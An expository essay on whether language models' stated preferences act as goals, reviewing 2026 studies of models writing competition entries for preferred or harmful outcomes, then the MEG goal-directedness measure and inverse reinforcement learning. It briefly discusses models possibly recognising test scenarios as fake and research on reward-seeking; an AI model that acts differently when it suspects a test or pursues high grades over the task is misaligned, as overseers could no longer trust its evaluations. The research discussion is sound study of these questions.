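People who want something usually put some effort into getting it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models do the same. They first elicited the preferences of seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, in four areas. These were saving the lives of people from various religions, saving the lives of people from various countries, saving the lives of animals of various species, and political policies. Utilities fitted to each model's choices predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model in every area.

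The models then wrote persuasive essays, abstracts for grant proposals and reports on technical incidents, and translated passages from Chinese into English. Each prompt described a competition and said that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. Each model did every task twice, once for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and once for an outcome from the bottom third. For example, one outcome might be saving 60 giant pandas and the other saving one cockroach. The researchers made 75 such comparisons for each combination of model, task and area, or 8,400 in total.

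Three other language models judged the entries without being told which outcome was at stake. They compared each pair in both orders, and the majority verdict decided the result. More than half the pairs ended in a tie, leaving 3,865 with a winner. If the preferred outcomes had motivated the models that wrote the entries, the entries written for those outcomes should have won clearly more than half of these 3,865 pairs.

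The entries won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. This null result would mean little if the models could not vary the quality of their writing or the judges could not detect the difference, so Zhou and Ackerman ran three more comparisons with the same tasks.

| Difference between the two prompts | Entry counted | Share of wins | 95% interval |
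|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high or low | Ranked high | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Exhortation to try hard, or none | With exhortation | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| Model told it is "world-class" or "skilled" | "World-class" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome, or no outcome | Harmful | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The exhortation to use "the maximum care and effort available to you" reliably improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. Incident reports, for example, became about 66 words longer and included more concrete follow-up actions. The models therefore had room to improve, and the judges could detect improvement.

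The preferred side showed no reliable tendency to win more often as the gap between the two utilities grew. It should have done so if the problem was that the preferred outcomes were not attractive enough. The models wrote no better even when 1,000 lives could be saved than when nothing was at stake. Letting them reason before they wrote their essays made no difference.

The researchers also found no effect on tests of mathematics and coding, but this adds little because a strong appeal for effort did not raise scores on such tests either, according to *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about the study. The main result also leaves room for a small effect. Grant abstracts for preferred outcomes won 53.8% of the time, and the interval around that figure only just includes 50%. Because of the cost, Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most capable models available.

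### Why did harmful outcomes lower quality?

The models did write differently when the sponsor planned something terrible, such as developing biological weapons that target particular ethnic groups. Some refused, and the researchers removed those responses. The remaining entries were still worse than those written with no outcome at stake, especially the grant abstracts, which won only 29.9% of the time. So an outcome mentioned in the prompt can change how well a model performs.

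One explanation is that the models were trying to prevent the harm, which would be a goal in a fairly ordinary sense. Another is that developers train models to refuse requests involving such harm, and this training led them to partly refuse the task. Researchers could distinguish the two by telling models that a winning essay would *stop* a weapons programme. A model trying to prevent harm should then write better, whereas a model that was partly refusing might write worse because the prompt mentioned weapons.

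The main experiment shows a hint of the same effect. Among the 10% of pairs with the largest utility gaps, the entry for the preferred outcome won 57.3% of the time. According to the post, this came from the political policies, where models seemed to do worse work for policies they ranked low but no better work for those they ranked high. In the other three areas, even the lowest-ranked outcome saved a life, so models had nothing to resist. The study is therefore better evidence that models don't work harder for outcomes they rank high than that they never hold back on outcomes they rank low.

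### Did the models believe the offer?

A commenter on the post objected that the models could probably tell the scenario was fake. This would matter a lot on action-based theories of desire, because someone who wants to save pandas has no reason to polish an essay for a sponsor they think is made up.

Zhou and Ackerman reply that the harmful outcomes appeared in the same kind of prompt and did affect the writing. This shows that the models took account of the outcome, but not that they believed it was real, since a model trained to avoid harmful content might react to it even in an obvious fiction. They also had two other language models examine the tested models' written reasoning, which rarely expressed suspicion and much more often took the scenario at face value. This is better evidence that the models believed the scenario, although a model's written reasoning may leave out its doubts.

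The prompts told the model to focus solely on its topic and not to mention the competition or the sponsor. This was meant to keep the judges from learning the outcome, but a model could have read it as an instruction to ignore the prize. The harmful outcomes had an effect despite this wording, though perhaps only because they were so alarming.

Another commenter asked how people would behave in the same situation. It is not obvious that people would write a better essay about bike lanes for 60 pandas than for a cockroach. The study had no human comparison group, so it cannot show that models differ from people in this respect. According to the post, human data would be useful, but collecting it was beyond the project's scope and budget. The study still shows that a model's ranking of outcomes was almost useless for predicting how well it would write.

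### Evidence that preferences affect behaviour

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, found stronger links. They asked five models to compare 72 entities that a user might donate to, and ranked the entities from the answers. In separate conversations, they asked the models to advise a user on which of two entities to support, without telling the models to act on their preferences. The advice followed the ranking almost perfectly, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.98, where 1 would mean an identical order. The models were also more likely to refuse to advise on entities they ranked low.

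These results show that a preference expressed in one conversation can carry over to another, and that it may influence users who don't know about it. But telling a user which of two entities to support is very similar to stating a preference between them. The prompt also described the decision as subjective, which may have led the models to rely on their own ranking.

Slama and colleagues then gave the models reading-comprehension questions and told them that correct answers would win money for a particular entity. Two models were slightly more accurate when the money would go to an entity they preferred, one was slightly less accurate, and two showed no clear difference. The differences were under one percentage point. Preferences had no detectable effect on harder tasks that involved tools such as web search, but the researchers tested only ten entities per model on these tasks and could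 have missed a small effect.

Slama and colleagues suggest two explanations for their results. Training models to be helpful may suppress the influence of preferences when a user needs help, in which case the preferences could still affect behaviour in situations where helpfulness matters less. Or the preferences may be shallow associations that the models picked up from their training data, which the researchers think is probably what explains the results.

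*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more positive conclusion, that language models behave as if they have motivation. The researchers asked five older models, including GPT-4o, to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do each of about 1,300 tasks. Explaining computer code tended to score high, and counting to a billion scored low. When a model had to choose between two tasks, it usually chose the one it had rated higher in a separate session. Its ratings also correlated with the quality of its work, as judged by another language model (0.33 for ratings given before the task and 0.41 for those given afterwards).

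The choice experiment stopped each model before it began the task it had chosen, so it again measured choosing rather than effort. The correlation with quality is also a problem because it compares different tasks. A model that rates counting to a billion at 5 out of 100 may just be predicting that it will do the job badly. Zhou and Ackerman avoided this by keeping the task the same and changing only what would happen if the model did it well.

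Nahum and colleagues also changed the prompt while keeping the task the same. Promising the model $1,000 raised its reported motivation but had mixed effects on the quality of its work. Telling it that the task was probably too difficult and that "there is no point in trying hard" reliably made the work worse. This is close to telling the model to try less, whereas Zhou and Ackerman's exhortation told it to try more. In both studies, telling a model how hard to try affected its work more reliably than offering it a reward. A threatened loss of money is a partial exception, since it had a stronger effect than the promised gain in every model except Llama 3.1.

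### Choosing and striving

A consistent ranking of outcomes is a disposition to choose some outcomes over others when asked. Having a goal normally involves a disposition to strive as well. Ryle's greedy gardener is disposed to strive for money, and merely believing that money is better than orchids would not amount to the same thing. People have many preferences that they don't strive to satisfy. Someone may sincerely think that one distant charity deserves money more than another, and recommend it to a friend, without ever working longer to support it.

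The evidence so far suggests that most of the preferences researchers have elicited from language models work as judgments about what is better rather than as goals. If we say that a model *thinks* it is better to save pandas than cockroaches, we can predict its answers to paired choices and probably its advice about donations. If we say that it *wants* pandas saved, we should also expect it to write a better essay when a sponsor offers to help pandas in return, and it doesn't. An interpretationist could still attribute the desire by adding that the model did not believe the sponsor, but without independent evidence of disbelief, the simpler attribution is better.

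Even a model's disposition to make certain choices may hold in fewer settings than it seems to. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to standard preference questions with their choices in strategic games. The preferences that best explained the answers gave more weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment than the preferences that best explained the choices in games.

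Evidence from inside the network does not yet show that reported preferences work as goals. Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes to predict an outcome's utility from a model's activations. In larger models, the probes predicted the model's choices almost as well as utilities fitted directly to those choices. But the probes learnt from the same choices, so they could have found a state that tracks which outcomes the model will call better, whether or not that state affects how hard the model works.

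Language models may still have goals that the lists of outcomes leave out, such as getting a high score from whoever grades their work, which is the subject of research on reward-seeking. Given these results, though, a change in a model's answers is weak evidence of a change in its goals. Mazeika and colleagues retrained Llama 3.1 8B to give the answers that a simulated citizens' assembly would give, and its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. They describe this as rewriting the model's utilities. The retraining clearly changed what the model chooses, but finding out whether it also changed what the model works for would require running a test like the writing competition before and after the retraining.

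## How can one measure how well a goal predicts behaviour?

A language model's ranking of outcomes predicts which outcome it will choose next, but barely helps predict how well it will write an essay to bring that outcome about. To compare such goal attributions, we need a number for how much each one helps predict behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues designed such a measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which expresses Dennett's intentional stance as a calculation.

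### Turning a goal into a prediction

Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability, and goes to the cheese 80% of the time. To measure how well the goal of getting cheese predicts this behaviour, we first write the goal as a utility function that gives +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.

To predict the mouse's behaviour from the utility function, we also need to say how good the mouse is at pursuing it. If we assumed the mouse was perfect, we would predict with certainty that it would go to the cheese, and a single wrong turn would prove us wrong. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of success the mouse could have, from always missing the cheese (an average utility of −1) to always getting it (+1).

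Many policies can have the same average utility. A mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time has an average utility of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and so does a mouse that always gets the cheese when it is on the left but only 60% of the time when it is on the right. For each level of average utility, the researchers take the policy with the highest entropy, which is the most random policy that succeeds that often. At 0.6, this policy goes to the cheese 80% of the time on both sides. The hypothesis that the mouse wants cheese gives us no reason to expect it to do better on the left, so the prediction shouldn't assume it will.

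When there is only one decision to make, these most random policies all have the same form. The probability of taking action d in context c is

π_β(d | c) = exp(β × E[U | d, c]) / Σ exp(β × E[U | d′, c])

where E[U | d, c] is the average utility that results from d in that context, and the sum runs over all the available actions d′. The number β is called the rationality parameter. When β is 0, the policy chooses at random. As β rises, the policy favours the better action more and more strongly, and a negative β makes it favour the worse one. For the mouse, the probability of going to the cheese is e^β / (e^β + e^−β), which equals 0.8 when β is ln 2.

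Brown and Young used the same kind of formula for their maze agents. In it, the chance that an agent reaches one object and not the other depends on the difference between the objects' scores. They fitted the formula separately to each of 12 agents trained on one object and 96 trained on two in succession.

The last step is to find the value of β that best predicts what the mouse actually does, and to subtract the score of someone who guesses at random:

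MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π[ Σ ( ln π_β(d | c) − ln(1/n) ) ]

Here π is the observed policy, n is the number of available actions, and the sum covers every decision the system makes. E_π is the average over what the observed system does. The logarithms are natural, so the result is in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

The best β for our mouse is ln 2, which correctly predicts that it goes to the cheese 80% of the time. Each time it does, the prediction scores ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47, because it gave that choice a probability of 0.8, compared with 0.5 for a coin toss. Each time the mouse goes the other way, the score is ln(0.2/0.5) = −0.92. The average is 0.8 × 0.47 − 0.2 × 0.92 = 0.19 nats. If the mouse always went to the cheese, the best β would be infinite and the score would be ln(1/0.5) = 0.69 nats.

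MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence that the policy is goal-directed rather than purely random. One trial with the 80% mouse provides little evidence, but 20 trials would provide about 3.9 nats on average, which corresponds to odds of roughly 47 to 1 in favour of the cheese-seeking hypothesis.

When a system makes several decisions in a row, the benefit of an early action may come only later. The researchers therefore work backwards from the last decision and give each earlier action a value that includes the utility expected to follow from it. To find the best β, a computer starts with a guess, works out the policy it implies, and compares that policy's average utility with the observed system's. It raises β if the observed system does better, lowers β if it does worse, and stops when the two match. The search can't get stuck at a second-best value, because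 predictive accuracy has only one peak as β varies.

Researchers can't compute MEG from recordings of a system's behaviour alone, because the procedure requires an environment in which they can try out policies. MacDermott and colleagues also warn that the procedure may take too much computation in large environments, and their experiments were small.

### What the scores mean

A completely random policy always scores 0, the minimum. The maximum is the sum of ln n over all decisions, where n is the number of options at each decision. A policy reaches this maximum if it is the only optimal one. If many policies are optimal, following one of them is weaker evidence of a goal, because the system could more easily have done so by accident.

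The maximum score grows with the size of the task. It is 0.69 for a single choice between left and right, and 13.9 for ten moves with four options each. A score of 2 would therefore be impossible in the first task and rather low in the second.

With MEG, it makes no difference whether we write the cheese as worth one point or two, because doubling the utilities halves the best β and the prediction stays the same. This isn't true of an older method from inverse reinforcement learning, the field that tries to infer rewards from behaviour. If researchers put the utility function into the formula with β fixed at 1, the average log-probability of a perfect mouse's moves is −0.13 when the cheese is worth one point and −0.018 when it is worth two. The mouse would seem more goal-directed only because we had chosen bigger numbers.

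Multiplying the utilities by −1 doesn't change the score either, so a mouse that always runs away from cheese gets the same 0.69 as one that always runs to it. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by saying that they are measuring how unlikely it is that a system's result was an accident, and always avoiding cheese is no more accidental than always pursuing it. They also describe a signed version of the score, which is negative if the system does worse than a random policy.

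A system always scores 0 for an outcome it can't affect. Suppose we ask whether the mouse is trying to make it rain tomorrow. None of the mouse's policies affects the weather, so the most random policy that achieves the expected amount of rain is a coin toss. That policy scores the same as a random guess, so subtracting the random guess's score leaves 0.

A robot that always turns left also scores 0 for cheese, because it finds the cheese half the time, as a random mouse would. But it scores the full 0.69 for ending up on the left.

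If researchers don't know which utility function to test, they can choose some target variables, try every utility function that depends on those variables and keep the highest score. When the only target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are effectively three options. The mouse may prefer getting it, prefer not getting it, or be indifferent.

### A grid with a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tried out the measure in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, but the rest of the top row is a cliff. A wind sometimes blows the agent one square further up than its move would take it. The agent gains 10 points for each step in the goal square, loses 10 for each step on the cliff, and loses 1 for each step anywhere else.

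In the first experiment, the agents followed the best policy but made a random move some fraction of the time. An agent that moved randomly one time in ten scored 2.4 for the reward it was supposed to earn, and one that did so half the time scored 0.2. The researchers also searched for the most predictive utility function by letting a small neural network give each square a value. This gave much higher scores, 26.1 and 2.9, but they too fell almost to zero as the moves became more random.

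The gap between 2.4 and 26.1 probably has to do with the kind of mistakes the agents made. A policy of the β kind makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. The CliffWorld agents made random moves however harmful the result, even next to the cliff. Matching their poor total requires a low β, which makes the predicted moves nearly random everywhere. A learnt utility function doesn't have to give the cliff such a large penalty, so it can predict the same moves much better. If this is right, a system can do the best thing nine times out of ten and still get a low score because it makes serious mistakes as often as minor ones.

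The second experiment used agents that always followed the best policy, but varied how many squares counted as the goal.

| Goal squares | Score for the actual reward | Best score found for any utility function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

With more goal squares, the task is easier and more policies do well, so success is less impressive. This is why the score in the middle column falls, although it rises again slightly at four squares. The right-hand column stays high because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares. A utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its route better than the actual reward did.

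In the first row, the best score found for any utility function is lower than the score for the actual reward. It should be at least as high, assuming that the neural network can represent that reward, but it came out lower because the search can settle on a utility function that isn't the best one. MacDermott and colleagues point out that their method gives only a lower bound in such cases.

### Testing the retrained mouse

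Suppose that the mouse went to the cheese 80% of the time everywhere before its makers retrained it to avoid cheese in lit rooms only, and that it now does so 80% of the time in the dark and 20% in the light. The table shows its scores for two goals, depending on how many of the test rooms are lit. The second goal is to get the cheese in the dark and avoid it in the light.

| Lit test rooms | Overall rate of going to cheese | Score for cheese | Signed score for cheese | Score for the second goal |
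|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 10% | 74% | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| 25% | 65% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.19 |
| All | 20% | 0.19 | −0.19 | 0.19 |

The cheese utility function doesn't depend on the light, so it gives the same prediction in every room. At best, that prediction is the mouse's overall rate. When half the rooms are lit, this rate is 50%, and the prediction is no better than a coin toss.

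Someone who tested the mouse only in lit rooms would get 0.19 before and after the retraining and might conclude that nothing had changed, even though the mouse's behaviour there had reversed. The signed version would show the reversal by going from 0.19 to −0.19. Testing in equal numbers of lit and dark rooms would give 0, as if the mouse had lost interest in cheese, although the position of the cheese still affects where it goes in every room.

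The second goal has the same score in every row because it takes the light into account. In tests with no lit rooms, it predicts the same behaviour as the goal of getting cheese, so no score could distinguish them. If the mouse went to the cheese 95% of the time in the dark and 5% in the light, the pattern would be the same, with 0.49 in place of 0.19.

MacDermott and colleagues explicitly allow the target variables to include things the system only observes, such as the light, because some agents receive an instruction as part of their input. An agent that goes to a square when told to and stays away when told to avoid it may score 0 for reaching the square but will score highly for following the instruction. For a chatbot, the relevant part of the context might be the user's request or a remark that someone is watching.

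The mix of situations can also depend on the system itself. The researchers note that two almost identical policies may get very different scores if they differ in their first move, because that move can take them to different parts of the environment. They suggest it might help to change the environment deliberately and see which goals still predict the system's behaviour, but leave this for later work.

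### A goal that fits any behaviour

Adding variables can never lower the best score, because all the earlier utility functions are still available. We could keep adding variables until we found a goal that fitted perfectly, but we might learn very little from it.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, discusses an extreme case, a creature that just twitches on the ground. We can describe it, or any other system, as maximising a utility function that gives 1 if it does what it actually does in each situation and 0 otherwise. If a system's policy is deterministic, meaning that it always does the same thing in the same context, that policy is the only optimal one for this utility function. By the result about the maximum, it gets the highest possible score. The twitching creature, the left-turning robot and a champion chess program would all be perfectly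 directed at their own actions.

Similarly, *From r to Q* (2024) shows that a language model is always the best policy, in the partly random sense used here, for some reward on the tokens it produces. One such reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to each token. With β set to 1, the formula turns these logarithms back into the original probabilities, so the prediction matches the model exactly.

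The score then depends only on how predictable the text is. If a model chooses among 100,000 tokens, the highest possible score is ln 100,000, or about 11.5 nats, per token. A program that prints the same word forever would reach that maximum, and a model that writes varied and thoughtful answers would score lower. MacDermott and colleagues therefore advise against measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it outputs.

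Their remedy is to choose target variables, such as the system's position in a grid, that leave out its actions. They mention that one could also penalise complicated utility functions. This idea is close to Dennett's account of real patterns, since a utility function that lists every move is as long as the behaviour it should summarise.

Leaving out the actions works only if we can't infer them from the remaining variables. If the mouse makes a single move in a grid, we can infer exactly which move it made from the fact that it is now on the left. Similarly, what appears on the user's screen is an outcome of a chatbot's behaviour, but it is just the text the chatbot wrote. Whether the user's program runs or whether the user agrees to buy something would be a more informative outcome, because many different texts could lead to the same result.

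Arghal and colleagues avoided the problem by judging their language model on its moves across a grid rather than on its text. Their experiment also shows why a low score can mislead. The model's moves became more random on grids that were larger or had more walls, so its MEG score per move would probably have fallen too. That would suggest that the task had become harder, not necessarily that the model was less directed towards the goal. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to separate these explanations by measuring how far a model uses the abilities it has already shown on parts of a task.

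Grace accepts that we can describe any behaviour as the pursuit of something, but doesn't think this makes the idea of pursuing a goal empty. She imagines two parked cars with a couple in each. The first couple are happy to sit there, while the second are stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. Both cars have behaved the same way so far, so a utility function that rewards staying parked would fit both perfectly. But the second car will probably drive off once the couple settle their argument.

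A measure based on the cars' behaviour so far can't capture this difference, because the difference is internal. MacDermott and colleagues agree that examining a system's internals could have advantages. They hope eventually to apply MEG to utility functions that depend on a neural network's internal activity.

### What if there is no cheese?

The most direct criticism of MEG comes from Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They start by imagining that somebody has taken the cheese away. No strategy will then get the mouse any cheese, so wandering at random is as good as any other. They conclude that, unless we qualify the definition, any agent is goal-directed towards anything outside its influence.

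This would be a serious problem for the informal definition, which calls a system goal-directed if the hypothesis that it is optimising something predicts its behaviour well. The formula avoids the problem by subtracting the score of a coin toss. With no cheese in the grid, a coin toss is the only prediction available, so the result is 0. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge this in a footnote but reply that 0 is also the highest score any behaviour can get in this grid, so all behaviours are still equally goal-directed towards the cheese. That is true, but they are equal because none of them provides any evidence of a goal, so the tie doesn't show that the measure is defective.

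They also describe a stone that craves cheese and a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes. The stone can do only one thing, so its maximum score is ln 1 = 0. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that MEG may already handle the stone, but think that the black hole depends on how we set up the model. The proof that a system scores 0 for what it can't affect assumes a diagram with no path from the system's decision to the utility, and someone might draw such a path for the black hole. But even with that path, the score is 0 if both moves lead to equal utility, because every policy then does equally well.

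These examples do point to a different limitation of MEG. In a grid without cheese, a mouse that badly wants cheese and a mouse that is indifferent to it will both score 0, and we would have to add cheese to tell them apart. Rajcic and Søgaard want a measure to distinguish having a goal from being able to reach it, and MEG can't do so here. MacDermott and colleagues say that a lack of evidence for goal-directedness doesn't show that a system has no goal.

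Rajcic and Søgaard raise another difficulty by adding a second mouse. If one mouse sees the other walking away from the cheese, it has to decide whether the other is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell, and what each should do depends on what the other will do. They argue that the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable. We can keep it manageable by fixing the second mouse's policy and treating that mouse as part of the environment, but the score then covers only the first mouse's behaviour against that opponent. This is a drawback for systems such as chatbots, because the people who use them adapt to them.

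### This cheese, any cheese or an end to hunger?

A stronger objection concerns how precisely to describe the goal. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or only to stop being hungry. It might want to eat the cheese now, or to claim it now and eat it later. However we describe the goal, we can add another condition and ask whether the mouse's goal includes that too.

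If every test uses the same piece of cheese and an equally hungry mouse, all these goals lead to the same predictions and so get the same score. A more careful calculation or more trials of the same kind wouldn't separate their scores.

We can separate any two of these goals by changing the test. Suppose we feed the mouse beforehand in half of the trials. In those trials it isn't hungry, so the goal of ending hunger predicts that it will choose at random. If the full mouse still goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the goal of getting cheese scores 0.19 and the goal of ending hunger scores 0.10. If the full mouse wanders at random, getting cheese scores only 0.05, because the mouse now goes to the cheese in only 65% of all trials, while ending hunger still scores 0.10. So the measure can clearly distinguish two goals once we have thought to compare them. But we then have to design similar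 tests for cheddar and brie, for cheese now and cheese later, and for an endless list of other pairs.

When the tests don't separate two goals, searching for the most predictive one can also favour the narrower or nearer one. The CliffWorld agents with four goal squares looked as if they wanted only the nearest ones, since they had never needed the others. By a related theorem, if the mouse's moves affect its hunger only by way of the cheese, its best score for cheese is at least as high as its best score for hunger. MacDermott and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a system aiming at something next week will also show signs of it in what it does about tomorrow. The disadvantage is that a high score for an outcome doesn't show whether the system wants it for its own sake.

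The objection therefore still holds. It is stronger for language models, because "helpful", "pleasing" and "what a helpful assistant would say" are much harder to turn into variables than cheese is, and separating them would take many more tests.

Rajcic and Søgaard don't think that looking inside a system would settle which goal it has. A mouse could be searching for cheese while representing it only as something yellow. They also trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained classifiers to identify a network's task from its weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is only weak evidence that networks don't encode their goals. The weights determine everything a network does, so anyone could find out which task it had learnt by running it on a few examples of each. The weights therefore contained the information, even though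 those classifiers couldn't extract it. Probes of activations have been much more successful, for instance in the box-pushing networks.

### Is there an objective measure of goal-directedness?

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score describes how well a system fits the framework used to model it, not a property of the system itself.

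Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, reach a similar view for different reasons. They argue that we can decide whether something is an agent only relative to a "reference frame", a set of choices about where the system ends and its environment begins, which variables could be causes, what counts as a meaningful goal and what counts as adapting. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. We need some further principle to dismiss such goals as meaningless, and Abel and colleagues think the choice of principle is arbitrary.

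The retrained mouse supports part of this. It scores 0.19, 0 or −0.19 depending on the lighting, the variables and whether we use the signed version, and nothing about the mouse makes one of these the correct score. A reported goal-directedness of 0.19 therefore means little unless we also know which goal was tested and in what situations.

A measurement can be relative to something and still be objective. A passenger walking forwards through a moving train has one speed relative to the train and another relative to the ground. Similarly, once we have fixed the utility function, the variables and the test rooms, everyone who does the calculation correctly will get the same answer. The answer could also surprise them, as it would surprise the mouse's makers if they had expected the retraining to work in the dark.

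The comparison with speed is limited because we can convert one speed into the other if we know how fast the train is going, but we can't convert a score for cheese in lit rooms into a score for ending hunger in dark ones without running more tests on the mouse. No single number therefore captures how goal-directed a system is, though "no objective measure" is too strong a conclusion.

The choice of frame needn't be arbitrary either. Abel and colleagues suggest that Dennett's test of usefulness could help us choose, and Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using the measures as practical tools if researchers make their assumptions clear and apply the measures only where they fit. If the mouse will live in a kitchen where the light is on for half the day, its owner has a good reason to test it with the light on half the time. The owner also has a reason to include the light among the variables,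 because a score of 0 for cheese would not show what happens when the light goes off.

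## Can behaviour alone settle which goal a system has?

MEG measures how well a proposed goal predicts behaviour, whereas inverse reinforcement learning tries to find the goal. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and produces a policy that optimises it, while the inverse problem is to observe a policy and work out which reward it optimises. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed this problem in 2000. Researchers have since used inverse reinforcement learning to study animals and to teach machines by demonstration, but they have also proved that one can infer little about the reward from a policy alone.

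### One policy, many rewards

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent in a grid with walls. Wherever it starts, it takes a shortest path to a square called x and stays there. This policy is optimal if only x is rewarding, which is the obvious explanation. It is also optimal if another square, y, carries a smaller reward, so that the agent goes through y whenever a shortest path to x allows it.

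Ng and Russell found the exact condition that a reward has to meet. A policy π is optimal for a reward R if and only if, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here R lists the reward for each square. P_π gives the chance of moving from any square to any other under the policy, P_a gives the same chances for action a, and I is the identity matrix. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of its value a reward keeps if it comes one step later. The condition means that the agent can never gain by taking action a once and then returning to its policy. Many different rewards usually meet this condition. A reward of zero everywhere always does, because every policy then earns the same total.

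Some of this ambiguity is harmless, because doubling every reward or adding the same amount to each doesn't change what the agent should do. The question about y does matter, and we can answer it by moving the walls. Suppose γ is 0.8 and the agent heads for y when y is 4 steps away and x is 11. Then 0.8⁴ times the reward at y must be at least 0.8¹¹ times the reward at x, so the reward at y is at least 0.8⁷, or about 21%, of the reward at x.

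Amin and Singh show that an observer who can decide where every action leads needs few experiments to work out an agent's relative rewards. The observer pairs up the squares and lets the agent choose, on each square, between staying and moving to its partner. Each experiment eliminates half the candidates for the agent's favourite square. With 100 squares, seven experiments find the best one and seven more find the worst. On each remaining square, the observer then offers a choice between staying and a gamble that leads to the worst square with probability α and to the best one otherwise. If the agent is indifferent when α is 0.3, the square's reward lies 70% of the way from the worst to the best. Ten more experiments locate the α at which the agent is indifferent to within about 0.001, for all the squares at once.

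Real experimenters have less control, so Amin and Singh also simulated an experimenter who could only build walls in a 10-by-10 grid. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. Even the best single-maze method misjudged at least one square's reward by more than 5. Choosing each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining candidate rewards as possible was an effective way to recover the true ones.

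All these results assume that the agent acts optimally in every maze. If it can make mistakes, a new maze may not settle anything.

### The avoider that always errs

Suppose the retrained mouse now always goes to the cheese in the dark and away from it in the light. At least five explanations fit this behaviour perfectly.

| What the mouse wants | How it chooses its moves |
|---|---|
| Cheese in the dark, no cheese in the light | Always makes the best move |
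| Cheese everywhere | Makes the best move in the dark and the worst in the light |
| No cheese anywhere | Makes the worst move in the dark and the best in the light |
| No cheese in the dark, cheese in the light | Always makes the worst move |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed rule, whatever it wants |

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) define a planner as a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. The planner includes all of an agent's skill, biases and mistakes. They prove that for any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy, because a planner can ignore the reward and return the policy regardless. Behaviour therefore can't rule out any reward unless we assume something about the planner.

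Scientists often choose the simplest explanation that fits in such cases. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward, and they show that this preference doesn't help. We can turn the first row of the table into the fourth by putting a minus sign in front of the reward and another in front of the planner. This takes only a few extra characters in any reasonable programming language, so a perfect seeker and a perfect avoider that always errs are about equally simple.

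The explanation in the last row, that the system wants nothing and just follows its policy, is always among the simplest. Any program that contains a goal and a planner can also compute the policy, so describing the policy alone can't take a much longer program.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that the explanation we would accept for a human's behaviour is more complicated than these empty ones. For instance, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changes what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human goals and errors would have to include countless such details. This argument may not apply to a small maze agent with a simple goal and few biases, but the argument about minus signs applies to any system.

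Watching the system in more environments doesn't remove the problem, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what the system would do in every situation. The reversed explanation fits all of that behaviour.

People still judge each other's goals all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that these assumptions did not come from observation alone. Dennett's procedure makes such an assumption when it starts by treating the system as perfectly rational. Even the weaker assumption that a system usually gets what it wants when it can would rule out the avoider that always errs.

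The second row of the table is harder to exclude. If lit rooms are rare, a mouse that wants cheese everywhere and fails only in the light still gets what it wants nearly every time. Its makers would then have to decide whether retraining changed its goal or damaged its ability to reach cheese in the light.

Looking inside the system may help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice is playing poker against Bob and decides to call rather than fold. She may want to win money and think, from the cards, that her hand is probably better, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, from his confident play, that his hand is better. If Alice were a computer program, we could read the code and see whether she calls when her estimated chance of winning is above one half or below it. But this works only if the variable labelled as her chance of winning really represents that. Researchers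 face the same problem when they try to work out what the internal states of a neural network represent.

### When the assumptions are slightly wrong

Every workable method must assume something about the planner, and the assumption will rarely be exactly right. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out how wrong each of the three most common assumptions can be before the inferred reward is wrong even with unlimited data.

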